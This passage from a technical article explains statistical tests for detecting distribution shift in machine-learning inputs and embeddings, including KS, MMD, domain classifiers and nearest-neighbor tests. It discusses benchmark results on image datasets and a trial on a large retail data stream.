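For other kinds of shift, a real change in the outputs still implies a change in the inputs, but the inputs can change while the outputs stay the same. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Two rivals to testing one dimension at a time

Testing each coordinate separately misses changes in how the coordinates relate. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinates are always equal in the reference sample and always have opposite signs in the test window. Each coordinate's own distribution is unchanged, so per-dimension KS tests can't detect the shift, even though the two samples have no vectors in common.

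**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole vectors. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Rabanser and colleagues use

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. With n reference vectors x and m new vectors y, the statistic is

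MMD² = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(m(m − 1)) × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(nm) × Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the test window, minus twice the average similarity between them. If these averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1.10 = 0.14. If nothing has shifted, all three averages estimate the same quantity and the statistic is zero on average.

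The name comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), which defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, over a class of functions determined by the kernel. The formula above is an unbiased estimate of the square of MMD (*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, 2026). Kernels whose class is rich enough to tell any two distributions apart are called characteristic (*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). The kernel above is characteristic, so with enough data MMD can detect any change in the distribution of the vectors, including the one in the example.

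The p-value again comes from shuffling. The program computes the similarity of every pair once, and each shuffle only changes which pairs count as within a sample and which as between samples. Two samples of 200 need a 400 × 400 table of similarities, which is easy to compute, but two samples of 10,000 need a table with 400 million entries.

**The domain classifier** turns shift detection into a prediction problem. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) labels every reference input 0 and every new input 1, shuffles them together, and splits them into a training part and a held-out part. It then trains a classifier on the first part to tell old from new, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the second. If the two distributions are the same, the labels are no more predictable than coin flips, so the accuracy should be near 50%.

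With 200 inputs on each side and half of them held out, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 7. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 115 or more correct answers, or at 85 or fewer.

Splitting the data weakens the test when there are few inputs, because the inputs used for training can't also be used for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this as a drawback, along with the limited number of values the accuracy can take. With ten inputs in each sample, the classifier would learn from ten examples and then have to get at least nine of the other ten right to detect a shift. The loss is less serious in large samples. Ramdas and Wasserman's *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (2016) analyzed two normal distributions that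 differ only in their means. In that case, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier gives a test whose power improves at the best possible rate, even with the split.

The main objection to using a domain classifier for monitoring may be that it needs new training for every test window. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) left it out of their comparison in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* for this reason.

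### The Failing Loudly benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared these maps and tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. They created ten types of shift:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier
- the removal of images from one class ("knock-out")
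- a medium image change combined with knock-out
- a medium image change in a sample from a single class

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and every setting was repeated on five random splits, for a total of 30 runs per type of shift. The test samples had between 10 and 10,000 images, but only up to 1,000 for MMD because of the computation it requires. The significance level was 5%. PCA, random projections and autoencoders all reduced each image to 32 numbers, and the label classifier gave ten probabilities.

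The table shows the share of runs in which each method detected the shift.

| Numbers tested | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
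| Classifier probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The best method, and one of the simplest, was to run a KS test on each of the classifier's ten probabilities and apply the Bonferroni correction. Rabanser and colleagues had not expected per-dimension tests to perform as well as MMD despite the correction. At 1,000 images, the other five maps gave results between 0.54 and 0.56 with KS, so the choice among them hardly mattered.

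The classifier's probabilities were the best input for KS but the worst for MMD at 1,000 images, probably because KS depends only on ranks. If a slight blur lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.9999 to 0.999 on most images, their ranks change a lot, but MMD's kernel values barely change because the kernel's scale comes from the much larger distances between images of different classes.

Much of the signal came from the model's confidence. When the test used only the predicted class, with a chi-squared test on the class counts, detection fell from 0.47 to 0.22 with 100 images and from 0.70 to 0.46 with 1,000. Detection by the domain classifier rose from 0.01 with 10 images to 0.21 with 100, 0.51 with 1,000 and 0.67 with 10,000.

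These averages depend on the mix of shifts, because results vary greatly between types of shift. The next table compares KS on classifier probabilities with MMD on the untrained autoencoder, the best combination for each test.

| Shift | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Strong noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
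| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change with knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One class only, with medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

KS on the outputs did far better on adversarial changes, which is unsurprising because they are designed to change the output. MMD did better on medium and strong noise.

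Knock-out is a pure label shift, so the black-box proof applies to it, and the poor result comes from sample size. Removing every image of one class out of ten cuts that class's share from 10% to zero, a gap of at most 10 percentage points. With the Bonferroni correction for ten tests and samples of equal size, KS needs about 600 images in each sample to detect a 10-point gap. Removing half of the class creates a gap of 4.7 points, which takes about 2,700 images to detect, and removing a tenth creates a gap of 0.9 points, which takes more than 70,000. KS should therefore detect about a third of the knock-out shifts at several hundred images and two thirds at several thousand. The reported rates were 0.33 at 500 and 0.70 at 10,000.

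The share of altered images also affects detection of the other shifts. Averaged over all shift types, the detection rate of KS on the classifier's probabilities passed 0.5 at 50 images when the shift affected 50% or 100% of the images. When it affected only 10%, the rate was 0.25 at 100 images and 0.54 at 1,000.

The results seem reliable for the settings tested, because Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, closely reproduced the KS and MMD figures at the online retailer Trendyol. But all ten shifts are artificial changes to small images, and the samples are independent draws rather than a stream, so they have no dependence over time. Rabanser and colleagues list text and online data as open problems.

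### Real shifts without harm

Rabanser and colleagues also tested unaltered datasets. MNIST has an official split into training and test images, which researchers usually treat as random. The tests detected a shift between the two sets. Many of the images that the domain classifier scored as most typical of the test set were sixes, so they compared the sixes directly. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centered. A KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. They chose the digit after looking at the data, which makes a small p-value more likely, but correcting for ten digits would only raise it to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹.

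The shift is real but harmless to a digit classifier. Rabanser and colleagues found another harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They used views from 0° to 175° as the reference sample and views from 180° to 355° as the new one. The tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old. When the researchers shuffled the angles at random, the tests detected no shift.

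To tell such cases from harmful ones, they proposed a heuristic that ranks the new inputs by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to the new distribution. People label the top-ranked inputs, and the engineers check how often the deployed model gets those right. Low accuracy suggests a harmful shift. In the experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample, whereas other approaches to judging harm are designed to avoid needing correct labels. The ranking also selects the most unusual inputs, so if only a tenth of the stream has changed, accuracy on those inputs can be much lower than overall accuracy.

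### Looking further inside the network

Later researchers have mostly asked whether the classifier's outputs discard too much information. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) uses the connections between two layers of the network. For each input, it multiplies the weight of every connection by the activity of the unit it comes from, which gives a matrix called the activation graph. It averages these matrices over the training images of each class and represents a new image by its distances from the ten class averages. KS tests then compare each of the ten distances between samples, with the Bonferroni correction. The method differs from Rabanser and colleagues' best method only in how it maps images to numbers, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that map.

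Averaged over several image datasets and kinds of noise, blur and distortion, the new map had 40.7% power with 100 images, compared with 24.7% for the classifier's probabilities. With 1,000 images, power rose to 80.4% for the map and 59.2% for the probabilities. The largest differences came from shifts that barely affected the outputs. When Arnal and colleagues strongly blurred half of a sample of 100 MNIST digits, their test detected the shift in 92% of trials, compared with 5% for the test on probabilities. Power also depended on the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it was 44.9% for the last layer, 46.2% for the probabilities and 53.7% for the third layer from last. The map did not improve detection of label shift, which fits the black-box argument.

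Roschewitz and colleagues found the same division in medical images. They compared a KS test on the classifier's output probabilities with an MMD test on embeddings reduced to 32 principal components. The output test was better at detecting changes in the share of patients with the disease, while the embedding test was better at detecting changes of scanner. On mammograms from 250 exams, the output test detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while the embedding tests detected at least 80% with every trained encoder. On chest X-rays, the output test also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the mix of men and women.

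They warn against using the deployed classifier's embedding, because its training favors features that matter for one diagnosis. An encoder trained on images without labels describes them more generally, which they found useful for detecting subtle shifts. They also accounted for dependence between the four images in each mammography exam by shuffling whole exams instead of single images. This is worth copying, since splitting up the exams would have inflated the false-alarm rate.

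Badea and colleagues (2026) show how a model's outputs can stay the same while its embeddings change. Suppose a classifier computes its output from two embedding coordinates as 2a + b. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b changes the embedding but not the output. Real networks have many such directions. In the two X-ray classifiers that Badea and colleagues studied, the embedding has 1,024 numbers, but the final layer can respond to only 11 independent directions, leaving 1,013 that don't affect the output. They shifted embeddings along one of these 1,013 directions in six trials. MMD on the embeddings detected the shift in all six, and MMD on the outputs detected it in none.

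With 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur and lower contrast, the embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Badea and colleagues used MMD on the outputs, a combination that did poorly in the earlier benchmark, so the output test might have done better with another method.

Tests on outputs sometimes detect shifts that tests on embeddings miss. In two further networks, Badea and colleagues made the smallest change to the embeddings that would raise every output by a fixed amount before its conversion to a probability. The output test detected all four of the larger changes, but the embedding test detected none. A small shift in a direction that strongly affects the classifier's output can be hard to detect amid the embeddings' ordinary variation.

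The domain classifier also looks better in later work. In Koch and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, it outperformed both KS on the outputs and a version of MMD with a learned kernel. But it needs training images in addition to the test sample. For a change in image quality, 500 from each distribution were enough, while a change in the ratio of men to women took 30,000 from each to detect in 79% of trials. KS on the outputs needs no extra images, so the result doesn't contradict the benchmark. The network also has to be good enough for the task. When Koch and colleagues replaced their large network with a shallow one, detection of the quality shift fell from 100% to 18%.

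A company that does not know which kind of shift to expect can test both the outputs and the embedding. Roschewitz and colleagues run one KS test per class and one MMD test on the embedding, with a Bonferroni correction across all of them. The chatbot company has a single score, so it would need only two tests, each at the 2.5% level. With 200 prompts on each side, this raises the KS threshold for the score from 0.136 to 0.148. The KS test loses a little power, but the embedding test can detect changes that don't affect the score.

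## Why tests weaken in high-dimensional embedding spaces

A test on an embedding has to find a shift among hundreds of coordinates. Correcting for hundreds of simultaneous tests requires the least extra data, although it is the best-known difficulty. Detecting a shift spread thinly over many coordinates requires far more data, and some shifts leave the distribution of every individual coordinate unchanged, so testing each coordinate separately cannot detect them.

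The calculations below use an idealized embedding with 768 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. They also assume a reference sample so large that its noise is negligible, so the KS threshold is c/√m for a test window of m prompts.

### The correction is cheap

The Bonferroni correction for 768 tests raises c from 1.358 to 2.27. The number of prompts needed is proportional to c², so the correction multiplies it by (2.27/1.358)², or about 2.8.

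If the new prompts shift one coordinate by one standard deviation, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative curves is 0.383. This gap would reach the threshold with about 13 prompts if the engineers knew which coordinate to test. If they test all 768 with the correction, it takes about 35 prompts.

More coordinates increase the required sample size only a little, because the probability of a large gap under the null hypothesis falls rapidly, as 2e^(−2c²). The sample size grows by a factor of 3.3 for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama Guard 3, instead of 2.8, and the factor would be 4.7 for a million coordinates.

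A factor of 2.8 still matters if the window can't grow. With 13 prompts, the test on the right coordinate detects the shift well over half the time, while the corrected test on all 768 detects it only about one time in ten. Hinder and colleagues found this problem in simulated streams, using chunks of 150 or 250 observations. As they added coordinates that did not shift, every detector got worse, but per-dimension KS soon became unusable. Its smallest p-value stayed about the same in streams with a shift and fell in streams without one, as expected when the number of tests grows. A Bonferroni correction would have restored the false-alarm rate but not the separation between the two kinds of stream, because it multiplies all the p-values by the same number.

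### A shift spread over many coordinates

If a shift of the same total size, one standard deviation, is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each coordinate moves by only 1/√768, or 0.036 standard deviations, and the gap in each falls from 0.383 to about 0.014. It takes about 25,000 prompts for a gap that small to reach the corrected threshold.

The alarm will usually come sooner, because any single coordinate can raise it. With 768 independent coordinates, a few will exceed the threshold by chance long before the typical one does, and the probability of an alarm reaches 50% at roughly 900 prompts. If the coordinates rise and fall together, there are fewer independent chances for an early alarm, and the 50% point moves back toward 25,000 prompts.

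Either way, this weakens the test much more than the correction did. The embedding contains just as much information about the shift as before. If the engineers added up the 768 coordinates and tested the sum, the shift would again be one standard deviation, and 13 prompts would be enough. Per-dimension testing uses only the largest of 768 weak signals, even though the others are all evidence of the same change.

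### Changes that no single coordinate shows

Suppose one coordinate rises with medical vocabulary and another with requests for step-by-step instructions. In the reference sample, the two are unrelated. In the test window, the medical prompts are mostly the ones that ask for instructions, and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.9. Each coordinate on its own has a standard normal distribution in both samples.

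Per-dimension tests can't detect this change with any number of prompts, just as they couldn't detect the switch from equal to opposite signs. The change is large, however. The standard deviation of the difference between the two coordinates falls from 1.41 to 0.45, and a KS test on that difference would need only about 30 prompts to detect the change.

Experiments show that per-dimension tests can miss changes in the joint distribution. Hinder and colleagues used three simulated datasets. In two of them, only the correlation between features changes, and per-dimension KS did little better than guessing on both. Pullu and colleagues tested 20 public streams in which the features keep their distribution while the rule that assigns the class changes. They included the class as an extra column, so a change in the rule alters the joint distribution. MMD and KS on random projections detected the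 change in all five families of streams, but per-dimension KS missed it completely in two.

Those streams have only two to nine columns, though, and random projections do much worse in high dimensions.

### What a projection leaves out

Testing a few projections instead of all the coordinates reduces the number of tests. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if every one-dimensional projection had the same distribution in both samples, the full vectors would too. But a monitor can test only some projections, and 32 projections of a 768-dimensional embedding leave 736 directions perpendicular to all of them. In the idealized embedding, a mean shift along any of these directions does not change the projected data. Badea and colleagues' shift outside the 64 principal components is an example.

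Choosing the directions at random makes a complete miss unlikely, but it weakens the signal. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the direction of the shift is typically about 0.036, so a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.036 standard deviations in the projection. This is the same dilution as before, except that it now affects even a shift in a single coordinate. With 32 random projections and a Bonferroni correction, the chance of an alarm reaches 50% at roughly 1,000 prompts.

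The change in correlation is much harder to detect. It alters the variance of a typical random projection by about 0.15%, so a KS test on that projection would need more than 50 million prompts.

Pullu and colleagues repeated Rabanser and colleagues' image benchmark and found that KS on 32 random projections was the least sensitive of their three tests to added noise. With noise in every image, the median p-value of per-dimension KS fell below 0.05 at 50 images, while the median for KS on the projections was still 0.07 at 1,000 images. Hinder and colleagues also report that random projections do poorly in practice.

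### Extending the KS statistic to vectors

The KS statistic has a natural extension to vectors. Jacobs and Phillips (2025), in *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, follow an earlier definition by Bickel:

D = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|

Here z is a vector, and F(z) is the share of reference vectors that are at most z in every coordinate. In the correlation example, F(0, 0) is 0.25, because a quarter of the reference vectors have both coordinates below zero. With a correlation of 0.9, the share is 0.43, so the multivariate D is 0.18 even though D is zero for each coordinate separately.

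Finding the maximum is harder than in one dimension, where it always occurs at an observation. In several dimensions, the z that gives the maximum can combine the first coordinate of one observation with the second coordinate of another. Two samples of 200 give 400² = 160,000 candidates in two dimensions and about 10¹³ in five. Jacobs and Phillips found approximate algorithms whose running time is nearly proportional to the sample size, but only for up to four dimensions.

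In 1987, Fasano and Franceschini proposed a popular shortcut that compares the two samples only in quadrants with a corner at an observation, using every quadrant around each one. Jacobs and Phillips show that this makes the statistic unstable. In their example, almost all points lie near a diagonal line. One stretch of the line contains a quarter of the second sample, then half of the first, then another quarter of the second, and the samples are balanced elsewhere. A quadrant with its corner on the line can't isolate the middle group, so the largest gap is 0.25. Adding one point away from the line can create a quadrant that contains exactly the middle group, which raises the statistic to 0.5.

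In two dimensions, the null distribution also depends on how the coordinates are related. Ranking the pooled data in one dimension removes everything about the shape of the common distribution, but ranking each of two coordinates leaves the dependence between them. If the two sets of ranks are identical, the statistic reduces to the ordinary D, whereas if they are independent, chance gaps can appear in many more distinct regions, so D tends to be larger. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) cites simulations in which the two-dimensional null distribution was nearly the same for very different data, provided that the correlation was the same. The astronomy paper *A comparative study of host galaxy properties between Fast Radio Bursts* (2020) notes that Fasano and Franceschini's published p-values require similar correlations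 in both samples, which is a problem for a monitor meant to detect a change in correlation.

Shuffling whole vectors between the samples gives valid p-values regardless of the dependence, but it requires computing the statistic hundreds of times.

The definition suits embeddings badly even with unlimited computing power. For half of all vectors to lie below z in every one of 768 independent coordinates, z has to be at about the 99.9th percentile of each. The statistic can therefore compare either the extreme upper tails of all the coordinates or only a few coordinates, leaving the rest unrestricted.

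The multivariate versions of the KS and CvM tests perform only moderately even in low dimensions. In *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, Rolke (2026) simulated many kinds of change with 200 observations per sample, choosing the size of each change so that the best test would have 80% to 90% power. In five dimensions, KS and CvM both averaged 54% power, while MMD averaged 82%. In the two-dimensional cases where only the dependence between coordinates changed, KS averaged 47% and MMD 92%. A chi-squared test on a 5 × 5 grid reached 88% in those cases, but a grid with five bins per coordinate would have 5⁷⁶⁸ cells for a 768-dimensional embedding.

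MMD was not always the best choice either. In five dimensions, Rolke needed three tests to have at least one that performed well in every case. The MMD version in these simulations combines ten kernel widths, so the results don't carry over directly to a monitor that uses only one width.

### How MMD loses power

MMD compares whole vectors and needs no correction for the number of coordinates. Gretton and colleagues also proved that its estimation error doesn't grow with the dimension, and many people concluded from this that the test works well in high dimensions.

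Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, explain that a test can lose power as the dimension grows even if its estimation error stays constant, because the quantity being estimated can shrink toward zero. They also argue that earlier experiments had made the problem easier as the dimension grew. If every coordinate shifts by one standard deviation, each added coordinate provides more evidence of the shift. For a fair comparison, they hold constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable two distributions are. For normal data, this means keeping the total length of the shift fixed.

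For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ in every direction and means μ₁ and μ₂, and a kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²) of width γ, they derive

MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

The usual rule sets the kernel width to the median distance between points, which grows as √d. With γ = σ√d, a shift of one standard deviation gives an MMD² of 0.033 in 10 dimensions and 0.00048 in 768. In this example, MMD² falls at least as fast as 1/d whatever the width, and it shrinks exponentially if the width grows more slowly than √d. In simulations, power fell as the dimension increased at every width tested.

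The median rule is not always the best choice. With a matching kernel and data from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the ideal width grows in proportion to d. In 768 dimensions, the formula gives an MMD² of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at that width and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a width of √d. The test's noise also shrinks, so power falls by less than MMD² does, but larger widths still worked better in the simulations.

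In the normal example, MMD with a wide kernel behaves much like the sum of the squared differences between the two samples' means, with one term per coordinate. If the sum is scaled so that each term averages 1 under the null hypothesis, a shift of one standard deviation adds m to it, where m is the number of prompts in the window. The noise has a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39, and the 5% threshold lies about 65 above the null average, so the chance of an alarm reaches 50% at roughly 65 prompts. This number grows with the square root of the dimension, so MMD loses power compared with testing the right direction. However, it needs far fewer prompts than the 900 that per-dimension KS needs for the same spread-out shift, because MMD adds up the weak signals.

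For the change in correlation, the advantage is mostly theoretical. MMD will detect the change eventually, and would do so quickly if the embedding had only those two coordinates. But with the other 766 unchanged coordinates, the change affects only a small correction to the kernel values, while the noise comes from the much larger part of those values that compares means. By the same kind of estimate, MMD with the median width would need on the order of 100,000 prompts in each sample. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar failure in distance-based tests of whether two high-dimensional vectors are independent, which have no useful power when the vectors' coordinates are uncorrelated but depend on each other nonlinearly.

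Unlike KS, MMD also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, they dominate the distances, and a shift in the others hardly changes the kernel values. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference sample prevents this, although it amplifies coordinates that contain only noise.

### Learning the direction

If testing the right direction takes 13 prompts and testing everything takes 65 or more, one might try to learn the direction from the data. Domain classifiers and learned kernels both do this. With a learned kernel, engineers fit the kernel's width or underlying features on one part of the data, then run MMD on the rest. *Sliced* distances average one-dimensional comparisons over many random directions, but one version searches instead for the single direction with the largest difference.

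Searching for a direction uses up data because the estimate is noisy. Suppose the engineers estimate the direction as the difference between the two mean vectors, using 100 prompts from the window. In the idealized embedding, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true direction is about 0.34. That is nearly ten times the typical value for a random direction, but it still reduces the shift to a third of a standard deviation. A KS test along the estimated direction then needs about 100 more prompts, for a total of 200. MMD needs only 65 for a simple mean shift, so learning a direction is useful mainly for changes that MMD with a standard kernel detects poorly.

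The learner must also be able to represent the change. In Hinder and colleagues' experiments, a domain classifier based on logistic regression was no better than guessing when only the correlation changed, because no straight boundary separates the two samples. A nearest-neighbor classifier did best on correlated normal data, and random forests did well when the change was confined to the corners of a square. Contrary to their expectations, Hinder and colleagues did not see the random forests pick out the few relevant features among many irrelevant ones. They also report that kernels built from random forests trained to predict when an observation arrived dramatically improved detection in earlier work. They mainly recommend building as much knowledge of the application as possible into the representation.

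Slicing without a search over directions has the same weakness as random projections. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) notes that KS statistics averaged over the original coordinates should not respond directly to correlations, while those averaged over random directions may. In two dimensions, many random directions would show a change in correlation, but in 768 dimensions hardly any would.

### Counting nearest neighbors

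Nearest-neighbor tests depend only on which points lie closest to each other. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbor. With 250 points in each sample and no shift, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125. The test raises an alarm when the count is too high, which means that reference points tend to lie closer to each other than to points from the other sample.

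An older test by Henze makes the same count in both samples and adds the two, but in high dimensions the changes in the two counts can cancel. Suppose the new points have a larger variance than the reference points. In high dimensions nearly all of them then lie farther from the center, and two new points are usually farther from each other than either is from the reference points near the middle. The nearest neighbor of almost every point in both samples is therefore a reference point. The count rises to about 250 for the reference sample and falls to about 0 for the new sample, so the total is about 250, as it would be without a shift.

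In simulations, Zakharov and colleagues drew 250 normal vectors per sample in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When the variance increased, Henze's test lost almost all its power, while ASK-NN stayed powerful in every dimension and did better than MMD. When the mean shifted instead, MMD and Hotelling's T², a classical test for means, did better than ASK-NN.

The simulations increased the variance of the new sample but never reduced it. If the new points were instead more tightly clustered than the reference points, the reference points' nearest neighbors would be new points, and the count would fall toward zero. A test that rejects only for high counts would miss this shift, which might occur when a chatbot's traffic narrows to a single topic. Testing for low counts as well would fix the problem but slightly reduce the test's power.

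Zakharov and colleagues also tried real text embeddings, comparing human-written scientific abstracts with ones written by GPT-4. Most of the tests, including ASK-NN, separated the two groups with moderate sample sizes. However, ASK-NN's large-sample formula gave unreliable p-values on these embeddings, and the test's false-alarm rate could deviate from 5%. Shuffling the sample labels brought the rate close to 5% and kept most of the power.

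### A test on 137.5 million rows

In the largest trial, Pullu and colleagues tested five detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of the online retailer Trendyol. Most of the columns were constant. The ten with usable variation were three identifiers, the size of a product collection, and six measures of how similar the collection is to the item it was built around.

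The table had no record of outcomes, so they constructed a label as an eleventh column. At first, a row was positive if the images showed any similarity, which held for 22% of rows. The drift partly replaced this rule with one based on text similarity, which on its own would make 45% of rows positive. The other ten columns were unchanged. The switch was sudden, gradual (along an S-shaped curve), incremental (at a steady rate) or recurring (the old rule returned at intervals). Each type had a strong version, which changed 5% to 10% of all labels, and a weak one, which changed 0.3% to 0.6%.

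They split the stream into 50 windows of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. Exact MMD is impractical at this size, so their main method approximates it with random Fourier features. It passes each row through 200 random cosine functions, averages the results within each sample, and measures the distance between the two lists of averages. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of rows. Their second scalable method, sliced Wasserstein distance, measures how far the values have moved along random directions. The other three detectors used at most 20,000 rows per window.

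| Detector | Alarms in windows with drift | Alarms in windows without | Correlation with size of drift | Seconds per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension KS | 100% | 100% | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Exact MMD on 3,000 rows | 100% | 98% | −0.02 | 36 |
| Random-feature MMD | 40% | 3.2% | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 48% | 10% | 0.42 | 5.5 |

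These figures are averages over all eight scenarios. In the four with strong drift, random-feature MMD detected 80.4% of the windows with drift, again with 3.2% false alarms. Its correlation with the size of the drift was 0.94. It detected 95% of the affected windows after a sudden change and 71% after a gradual or incremental one. Sliced Wasserstein detected 83%, but with about 10% false alarms.

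The 3.2% false-alarm rate comes from a single window per scenario. This was almost certainly window 25, where the statistic jumped to about 20 times its usual pre-drift level. The rows in that window did differ from the reference sample, with collections 19% larger and similarity measures 11% to 13% lower. The alarm was false only because Pullu and colleagues had not caused the change. They also set the alarm threshold using the drift-free windows of one scenario, so the false-alarm rate partly reflects that choice. The estimates are imprecise because each scenario was run only once. The 95% for sudden drift is 20 out of 21 windows, with a confidence interval from 77% to 99%.

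The KS test always raised an alarm, which Pullu and colleagues trace to two identifier columns, one with 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. They ran the test on the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each window. These rows were not random samples, and the two sets covered different ranges of identifiers. At some identifier value, the cumulative shares differed by about 20 percentage points with or without drift. The threshold for an alarm, given these sample sizes and a correction for 11 tests, is only about 2.1 percentage points.

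The label column had a D of about 0.06, also above the threshold, so a test on that column alone could have detected the drift. But the detector reports the largest D over all the columns, which was always the 0.20 from the identifiers. A higher threshold would have stopped the constant alarms, but the statistic still would not have responded to the label.

Pullu and colleagues leave open whether the unequal sampling or the large number of distinct values caused the false alarms. By the rank argument, the sampling is the more likely cause, because if both samples were random draws from the same rows, the KS test would keep its false-alarm rate no matter how many distinct values a column had. Drawing both samples at random in the same way would therefore help, as would dropping the identifiers, whose numerical order is usually meaningless.

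Exact MMD also used rows from the top of each table, so the same problem may explain its constant alarms, though Pullu and colleagues suspect the kernel width. Random-feature MMD had an advantage because its threshold was based on windows without drift and so already allowed for any fixed difference from the reference sample. The comparison therefore reflects sampling and thresholds as much as the statistics themselves.

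Random-feature MMD detected none of the windows with weak drift, and sliced Wasserstein flagged 10% to 17% of them, not much more than its false-alarm rate. Weak drift changes the labels at one eighteenth of the rate of strong drift. Because MMD² grows with the square of this change, its signal is more than 300 times smaller under weak drift, well below the normal variation between windows.

A simpler test that compares the share of positive labels might have done better. At full strength, the weak drift should raise that share by about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors with 100,000 reference rows if the rows are independent. But the ordinary windows next to window 25 also differed from the reference by up to 2% on each feature, which for the label would be about 0.4 points. A test sensitive enough to detect the weak drift might also flag these harmless differences.

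Pullu and colleagues' reproduction of the 2019 image benchmark had an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the method. In their results, shift was harder to detect in color photographs than in digits. At 1,000 images, all three reproduced tests detected every combined change to the images and class mix in the digits, but only about 60% in the photographs. KS detected none of the adversarial changes to the photographs, and MMD detected 7%. The photographs have about four times as many pixel values as the digits, but they also vary more, so the number of dimensions is only part of the explanation.

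The Trendyol table has 11 columns, far fewer than an embedding. A shift of one standard deviation spread evenly over 11 independent columns moves each by 0.3 standard deviations, and per-dimension KS reaches its corrected threshold at about 210 rows. With 768 columns, the same calculation gives 25,000 rows.

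## Power against sudden and gradual shifts

The sample sizes so far apply when every input in the test window comes from the new distribution. In a stream, this is true only once the shift is complete and the window has moved past it. Until then, the window holds a mixture of old and new inputs, which is harder to distinguish from the reference sample. How long the mixture lasts depends on how gradual the shift is and how long the window is.

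### Four ways a stream can change

Hinder and colleagues distinguish four patterns of shift. In a sudden shift, the distribution changes completely from one input to the next, as it might when the chatbot launches in a new country. In a gradual shift, inputs come from both the old and the new distribution for a while, for example because users in that country sign up over several months. An incremental shift passes through intermediate stages, as when existing users slowly change how they write. In a recurring shift, an old distribution returns, as when students start asking homework questions again after the summer holidays. Souza, Chowdhury and Mueen call gradual shifts "oscillating" in *Unsupervised Drift Detection on High-speed Data Streams*.

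The KS test responds almost equally to gradual and incremental shifts. Suppose scores are normally distributed and their mean eventually rises by one standard deviation. Halfway through a gradual shift, half the inputs have the new mean, and the largest gap between the current and reference distribution functions is 0.191. Halfway through an incremental shift, every input has moved by half a standard deviation, and the largest gap is 0.197. The calculations below use gradual shifts, but they apply nearly unchanged to incremental ones.

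### The mixing share

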